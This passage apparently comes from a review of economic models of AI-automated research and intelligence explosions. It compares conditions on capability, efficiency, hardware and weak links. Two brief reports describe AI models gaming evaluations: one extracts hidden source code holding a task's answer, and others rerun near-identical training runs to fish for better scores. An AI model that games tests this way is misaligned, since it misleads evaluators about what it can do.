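| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

In the top row, extra AI labour soon stops helping because people can't keep up with their half of the work. In the column for 10 times human labour, extra capability stops helping because the laboratory has the labour of 11 researchers for every human it employs, and AI that can do more kinds of work only spreads that labour more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only efficiency gains produce more AI researchers from the same chips.

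### Why both conditions must hold

Both quantities depend on the technology level, A, which follows Jones's equation:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%, and each chip does η% more work.

Research output can never exceed the ceiling, which rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). It can't exceed total labour, L + X, either, and in the long run that rises in proportion to A^η. Since the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β, it can accelerate indefinitely only if both limits, raised to the power λ, rise faster than A^β. This gives two conditions:

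efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The condition on efficiency is the same as the r > 1 condition in single-index models, except that η now describes how efficiently trained AI models run. The condition on capability is new. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

For example, suppose λ = β = 1, η = 1.5 and μ = 0.3. Each doubling of A multiplies AI labour by 2.8, which more than makes up for ideas becoming twice as hard to find. But it raises the ceiling only 1.7-fold, so growth in the model eventually falls by about 15% with each doubling. A forecaster who looked only at efficiency would predict an explosion instead.

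AI never automates all research in this model, because α approaches 1 without reaching it. Progress can still explode if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Forecasters can therefore look at how quickly AI is taking over research tasks now, without first predicting when it will take over the last one.

### Estimating the two returns

If research effort and technology have grown steadily, both returns can be calculated as ratios of growth rates, as in earlier estimates of r. Tadepalli measured research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92, so the returns for efficiency are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

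Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows every AI research task and whether AI can do it. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer.

The next step is to find out how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli assumed that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and estimated k from the time people took to complete METR's test tasks. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The calculation uses these inputs, with growth rates in continuous terms:

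| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research effort per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

With compute fixed, only the growth due to software counts. The share of work left to people therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93). Dividing this rate by the product of (1−σ) and the growth of research effort gives capability returns of 3.45.

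Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency return is only 1.07. At that value, growth accelerates very gently in the long run, with the growth rate rising by about 5% each time cumulative research doubles.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when compute was growing.

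Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The central value for efficiency returns is based on four estimates that range from 0.1 to 1.4.

Efficiency returns also depend on how research effort is defined. Ho and Whitfill's broader measure, which includes compute for experiments, lowers them to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model but acknowledges that they could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

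Nobody has estimated σ for AI and human research tasks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the closest evidence, estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for training and experiments at four AI companies. The estimate was 2.58 when all research compute was counted and about zero when only the largest-scale experiments were. The capability condition would hold automatically if σ were 1 or more, while a σ of zero would lower capability returns to about 1.35 at the central values of the other inputs.

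The two conditions describe only the long run, so growth can accelerate for a while even when one of them fails. Suppose λ is 1, efficiency returns are 0.9, and AI labour rises from 10 to 100 times human labour while the automated share of tasks rises from 50% to 90%. Research output rises 16-fold and ideas become 13 times harder to find, so progress becomes almost a quarter faster. When AI labour rises another tenfold and 98% of tasks are automated, progress slows by about 3%, and later it slows more sharply. These simulations would count as "no explosion", but people living through the first stage might not be able to tell it from the start of one.

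### Two quantities that still depend on one A

Although capability and efficiency are separate in the model, each is a fixed function of A, so either one determines the other. At the central values, the share of work that only people can do falls by about 58% with every doubling of efficiency. Researchers can't choose to work on only one. In Li's model, by contrast, A₁ and A₂ each have their own research effort, and changing the mix of effort changes how fast each grows.

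The distinction between capability and efficiency affects the policy advice that Tadepalli draws from the results. Efficiency returns are usually lower than capability returns, so a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could concentrate on slowing efficiency gains. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But a company that faced limits on efficiency research could move its researchers to capability, and many discoveries improve both. A model with a single technology level, A, can't predict how well such a policy would work.

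The model also gives AI the same efficiency at every task it can do. In practice, the newest systems often need long chains of reasoning for the hardest tasks they can do. Tadepalli removed the part of time-horizon growth that came from larger training runs, but not any part that came from using more compute on each task. With a fixed number of chips, that extra compute would have to come from other work, so capability returns may be lower than 3.45.

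### Ranking tasks by length

Measuring capability by time horizon assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI. A ten-minute decision about which line of research to abandon may be harder than ten hours of routine programming. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its test tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and they have about three on average and never more than eight.

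A list of tasks would avoid this assumption. Epoch AI has drafted one of more than sixty AI research and development tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are judgements, but repeating them every year would measure α more directly.

The data on long tasks are also limited. Tadepalli estimated k from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When the estimate includes all tasks of more than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Those returns are still above 1, but with the lower k and a σ of zero they would be about 0.5.

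Time horizons are becoming harder to measure for newer systems. METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

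### A model in which the gains add up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strongly each part of the feedback loop currently responds to the previous one, without modelling individual tasks. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product of the three responses exceeds 1.

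Capability was measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, so the returns to research were about 1. With these values, progress accelerates by itself if one extra index point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, raises research effort by at least 15%.

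To roughly estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, so each point added about 9% to productivity. The product of the three responses is then about 0.56, so the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration.

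Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate such gains, and a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because research also needs compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

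An appendix models training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate stocks. More efficient training produces more capable AI, while more efficient inference provides more AI labour, and both help with research on either kind of efficiency. Suppose a 1% gain in either stock increases the yearly improvement in that stock by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Neither stock could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But when both stocks rise by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

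In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a strong effect in one stock can make up for a weak one in the other, while in Tadepalli's the weaker one eventually decides the outcome. The models disagree less than this suggests, because at any given moment capability and efficiency both contribute to research in Tadepalli's model too. But when σ is below 1, the contribution of the faster-growing one fades as the slower one becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by letting the responses change over time, but they don't predict how. Their condition is therefore better suited to judging whether progress is accelerating now, and Tadepalli's to judging whether the acceleration could continue.

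A similar bottleneck can arise inside the software. In another of their examples, training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An acceleration needs only the narrow ones. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose results computers can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at other work. Evidence from real work suggests that a model can score high on the index and still have such gaps. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from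 Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

### Whether more work can replace better ideas

In Tadepalli's model, weak researchers can't replace strong ones at a task they can't do at all, but at any task they can do, quantity still substitutes for quality. If first-year students can choose research directions, however badly, enough of them can do it as well as Radford. As in GATE, an AI that chose directions better than any human would count only as a larger number of AI workers. Tadepalli accepts this limitation but finds this substitution easier to believe for one task than for research as a whole.

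Cunningham and colleagues write AI labour as K · C^γ, where K is the compute that runs AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ determines how much extra compute a gain in capability is worth. From earlier studies they infer that improving an AI by one index point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at the 35% figure, that share would have to exceed half for one point to add the required 15%. AI companies have published almost no data on this share.

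Whether a fixed exchange rate between quality and quantity makes sense depends on the task. In Kortum's model, researchers who want a technique twice as good always have to multiply their attempts by the same factor. If good ideas have a thin-tailed distribution, that factor rises with each doubling, so replacing quality with quantity soon becomes impractical. In both cases, researchers must also be able to tell which attempt is best, since a thousand students might well propose an excellent experiment without anyone noticing it.

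On some tasks, a better AI replaces only a modest amount of human work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so an hour of work with Fable 5 was worth about 1.8 hours with Opus 4.6.

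On harder tasks there may be no exchange rate. In a July note on measures of AI ability, METR (2026) observed that an efficiency index would be enough if new models reached every score at a lower cost. But there is some reason to believe that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

Another METR experiment tested how much more the same AI can achieve with extra spending. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The Decoder reports that people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of work in total. The agents'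 early plateau supports the objection about first-year students, at least for the models tested, which did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything newer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required more originality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a training method. Their results were judged against a method that people had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

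GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training slower. Adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%, and even that improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and this raised their reported scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

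The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match it. Lack of a good idea therefore can't be the only reason for the earlier failures, because carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives a similar account of two case studies with open-ended research questions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

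The Epoch AI test is limited evidence about quantity and quality, because it covered a single invention and gave both models the same budget. Thousands of dollars of experiments were not enough, but the test does not show whether a hundred times as much would have been. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model several very different budgets and see whether its best method kept improving.

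## Software, hardware and general technology as separate stocks (2025–2026)

Most models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but over several years AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects by replacing the single technology level with linked stocks, mainly S for AI software, H for computing hardware and A for technology in the rest of the economy. Each stock has its own ideas production function, and progress in one can speed up research in the others, as in the models of Li and of Liu and Ma. Unlike those models, this one has AI do some of the research.

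### Two stocks that help each other

Take software and hardware first, with a constant number of researchers in each field:

growth of S = δ_S · H^a / S^β_S

growth of H = δ_H · S^b / H^β_H

The spillover a is the percentage by which software growth rises when hardware improves by 1%, and b is the effect of software on hardware research. Without spillovers, software and hardware growth would both fall towards zero, because ideas get harder to find in both fields.

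Suppose β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, and both spillovers are 0.5. Hardware eventually improves about 2.14 times as fast as software. When software improves by 1% and hardware by 2.14%, software's growth rate changes by −1 + 0.5 × 2.14 = 0.07%, and hardware's changes by 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.14 = 0.07%. Progress in both fields therefore accelerates, although neither could accelerate alone.

For software growth to speed up, hardware must improve more than β_S/a times as fast as software, which is 2 times here. For hardware growth to speed up as well, it must improve less than b/β_H times as fast, which is 2.5 times. Some ratio meets both requirements only if

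β_S · β_H < a · b

In the example, the product of the β values (0.2) is less than the product of the spillovers (0.25). If both spillovers were 0.4, their product would be 0.16 and growth would fade. Cunningham and colleagues build on this framework, and the same rule applies to their example of training and inference efficiency. Each of those stocks has a β of 0.3 and a spillover of 0.4, so the product of the β values (0.09) is again less than the product of the spillovers (0.16).

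### The full condition

AI labour is one source of such spillovers. If AI does some of the work in both fields, better software or better chips let the same number of chips run more AI researchers in each.

The full condition also includes the economy that pays for the chips. It uses these symbols:

- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of research tasks that AI does in software, hardware and general technology.
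- f_Y is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how fast ideas get harder to find in each field.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share.

Suppose effective compute, and with it the amount of AI labour, grows by 1%. If tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, research effort in software rises by f_S%, which eventually raises software (S) by (f_S/β_S)%. Likewise, hardware (H) rises by (f_H/β_H)% and general technology (A) by (f_A/β_A)%. The rise in A increases output by 1/(1−α) times that percentage, because a richer economy also accumulates more ordinary capital, as in Solow's model. AI labour in production adds another f_Y% to output.

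If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, effective compute grows at the combined rate of software, hardware and output. The original 1% therefore leads to a further increase of

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A)

percent. If this sum is 0.8, the next rounds add 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, and the total stays finite. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. (This assumes that researchers never duplicate work. Otherwise λ/β takes the place of 1/β in each term.)

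Bloom and colleagues' figures give β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. If β_S is also set to 1 and the labour share to two thirds, the condition gives the same thresholds that Davidson and colleagues calculated.

| Where AI does an equal share of the tasks | Effect per unit of automation | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1/6 = 17% |
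| All research and production | 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48 = 7.48 | 1/7.48 = 13% |

Hardware has by far the largest effect because its β is so low. In their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in producing final goods. In the condition, however, the effect is about ten times that of automating a task in general technology research (5/0.48) and five times that of automating one in producing goods.

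The thresholds are therefore only as reliable as the estimate for hardware. If chips became harder to improve and β_H rose to 0.4, the threshold for hardware research alone would double to 40%, and the threshold for the whole economy would rise from 13% to 20%.

Automation can speed up growth substantially before it reaches the threshold. With 8% automation everywhere, the sum is 0.6 and the successive rounds add up to 2.5 times the original push. At 12%, the sum is 0.9 and the rounds add up to almost ten times the original push. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation is enough to double long-run output growth. They also warn that an explosion might take many decades if automation is just above the threshold.

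### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output became infinite within six years. The sum in this case is 1 + 0.05 × 6.48 = 1.32, well above the threshold.

Software contributes exactly 1 to this sum. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers but also makes ideas twice as hard to find, and the two effects cancel, so the growth rate of software depends only on the amount of physical compute. With a fixed stock of chips, software would improve at a constant rate forever. The acceleration in the simulation comes from more and better chips, which let companies run more AI researchers and speed up software growth.

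The six-year figure is a rough illustration, as Davidson and colleagues say. Their calculation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and they add that physical limits on building compute could also affect the timing. They set its starting point from recent trends in AI progress, so it also assumes that historical returns to research will hold for far more research than anyone has observed.

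### Why software alone can give the wrong answer

Suppose β_S is 1.2, so the returns to software research are 0.83. A forecaster who looked only at software would conclude that progress fades even after AI has automated all software research. The table also includes the other stocks.

| Automation outside software research | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | Growth fades |
| 2% | 0.96 | Growth fades |
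| 5% | 1.16 | Growth explodes |

The software estimate is the same in every row, so it can't show whether growth explodes once the stock of chips can change, but it is still useful for shorter periods. Chan and colleagues note that companies can deploy better AI systems almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. An estimate below 1 therefore suggests that an acceleration on existing chips would fade, though it might resume when new factories open.

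Ignoring the other stocks can also distort the estimate of β_S. Suppose the true β_S is 1, software research effort and hardware both grow by 40% a year, and hardware has a spillover of 0.5 to software. Software then improves by (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1 = 60% a year. Crediting all of this to research effort would give a β_S of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and returns of 1.5, when the true returns are 1. A forecaster using that estimate would predict a software explosion on fixed chips, where the model gives only steady growth.

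Cunningham and colleagues divide the inputs further, into separate stocks of data and of compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. This creates feedback loops that don't involve software progress. For example, a more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more training compute or data, which makes the next AI more capable. This loop can describe a single company or a whole economy. Including the economic loops requires estimating five more responses, such as how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to be slower than the software loop and leave them out of their estimate.

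### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold back even millions of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far companies can substitute researchers for compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises costs will raise its compute per researcher by a factor of 10^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Compute per researcher doesn't change if σ = 0, and it rises tenfold if σ = 1, which leaves the shares of the budget spent on compute and wages the same.

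The first version of the estimate used two inputs, researchers and total research compute. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and compute per researcher rose even more steeply. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other.

The second version replaced total compute with the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest training run. As those runs grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless companies also run more large experiments.

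The two results have opposite implications for an explosion on fixed chips:

- If σ is above 1, progress explodes when λ exceeds β, the usual condition.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of research must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which would mean that a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement fairly implausible, so the choice between the two versions matters a great deal. They can't settle it with their data, because they had no yearly figures for research compute. Instead, they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments at one third of a training run per year, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed. They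 acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate is fragile too. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but their condition for an explosion is much stricter when σ is below 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could also be below 1 in that period.

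Their conditions also assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute an experiment needs. Suppose instead that each improvement halves both the compute needed to run an AI researcher and the compute needed for an experiment. The same chips then support twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the usual condition of λ above β applies again. But this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, because companies use the efficiency gain to make those runs effectively bigger, and the number of experiments at a comparable scale stays the same.

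AI researchers could loosen this constraint by learning more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not affect whether progress explodes. If that ability kept improving as AI improved, it would act like another growing stock.

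### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of compute, research takes time because some steps depend on the results of others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Jones's equation implies that enough engineers could, since any λ above zero lets progress increase without limit as researchers are added.

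Trammell therefore adds a stock of "parallelization technology", which determines how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. It includes ways to divide work and share results, such as the teams of AI agents that Anthropic has developed. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

Suppose a company can coordinate a million AI researchers. Growing from 10,000 researchers to a million speeds up progress, but growing from one million to ten million adds nothing until coordination improves. If coordination improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the model still predicts an explosion. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology level, the explosion comes later. If it improves only as fast as the technology level, growth becomes faster but does not keep accelerating.

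Nobody has measured how quickly coordination improves. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited research more than coordination did, so past data on research effort may contain little evidence about that rate. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

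### Weak links across the economy

The 13% threshold assumes that tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, so unlimited AI labour on even a few tasks makes output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, at which the scarcest tasks hold everything else back. They call these tasks weak links. (This is Charles Jones, of the ideas production function.)

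They first consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, with nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%, and with σ = 0.3 by less than 1%. If AI made all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3 but would more than triple with σ = 0.75.

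The same logic undermines the 13% threshold. If AI can do 13% of research tasks and σ is 0.3, even unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most (1−0.13)^(−1/0.7) ≈ 1.22. An explosion then requires AI to keep taking over new tasks, as in Tadepalli's condition on capability. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

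Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. In their model, ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and companies automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. Whether growth explodes depends on a quantity they call Φ, which plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition:

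Φ = (λ/β) · (θ_L + θ_K · s_K/(1−s_K))

Here s_K is capital's share of income, and θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1, β = 3, θ_L = 0.5 and a long-run capital share of about 36%. They choose θ_K to match either American private business as a whole or the computer industry.

| | Based on private business | Based on the computer industry |
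|---|---|---|
| θ_K | 4.13 | 9.96 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Long run | Growth settles at 19% a year | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

The last row assumes that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If people always had to do some fixed share of the tasks, growth would eventually slow in both cases to about the rate at which people become more productive.

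Even if θ_K were 10% higher in the first column, which would push Φ above 1, growth would still take many decades to speed up. In the second column, growth explodes after about 40 years with weak links, compared with about 23 years under a simple power law with the same Φ and initial growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

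These forecasts depend on how fast automation spread in the past. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT which tasks companies in each industry had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". By their figures, the productivity of machines in private business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If automation actually spread half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, this minimum gap shrinks to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as subject to change.

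The faster scenario may also be too slow for AI. Based on the history of the computer industry, it assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. But Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled every year since 2012. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% it attributes to the paper's fastest scenario. Faster software would still leave weak links wherever AI couldn't do the work, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will be able to do almost everything.

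### Each stock is still one number

Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different rates, but both rates follow from a single stock of ideas. Davidson and colleagues use several stocks, each a single number. The software stock, S, raises the productivity of all AI labour by the same factor, whether the AI is designing chips or serving customers, and the hardware stock, H, does the same for every use of a chip.

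The unit of each stock therefore matters as much as it did with a single A. The term f_S/β_S enters the condition in full only if the amount of AI labour is proportional to S. Davidson and colleagues use software estimates from Ho and colleagues, which measure training efficiency. If doubling training efficiency multiplied the number of AI workers by only 2^0.5, software's contribution to the sum would halve. In the simulation with full automation of software research, the sum would then fall from 1.32 to 0.82, and growth would fade instead of exploding.
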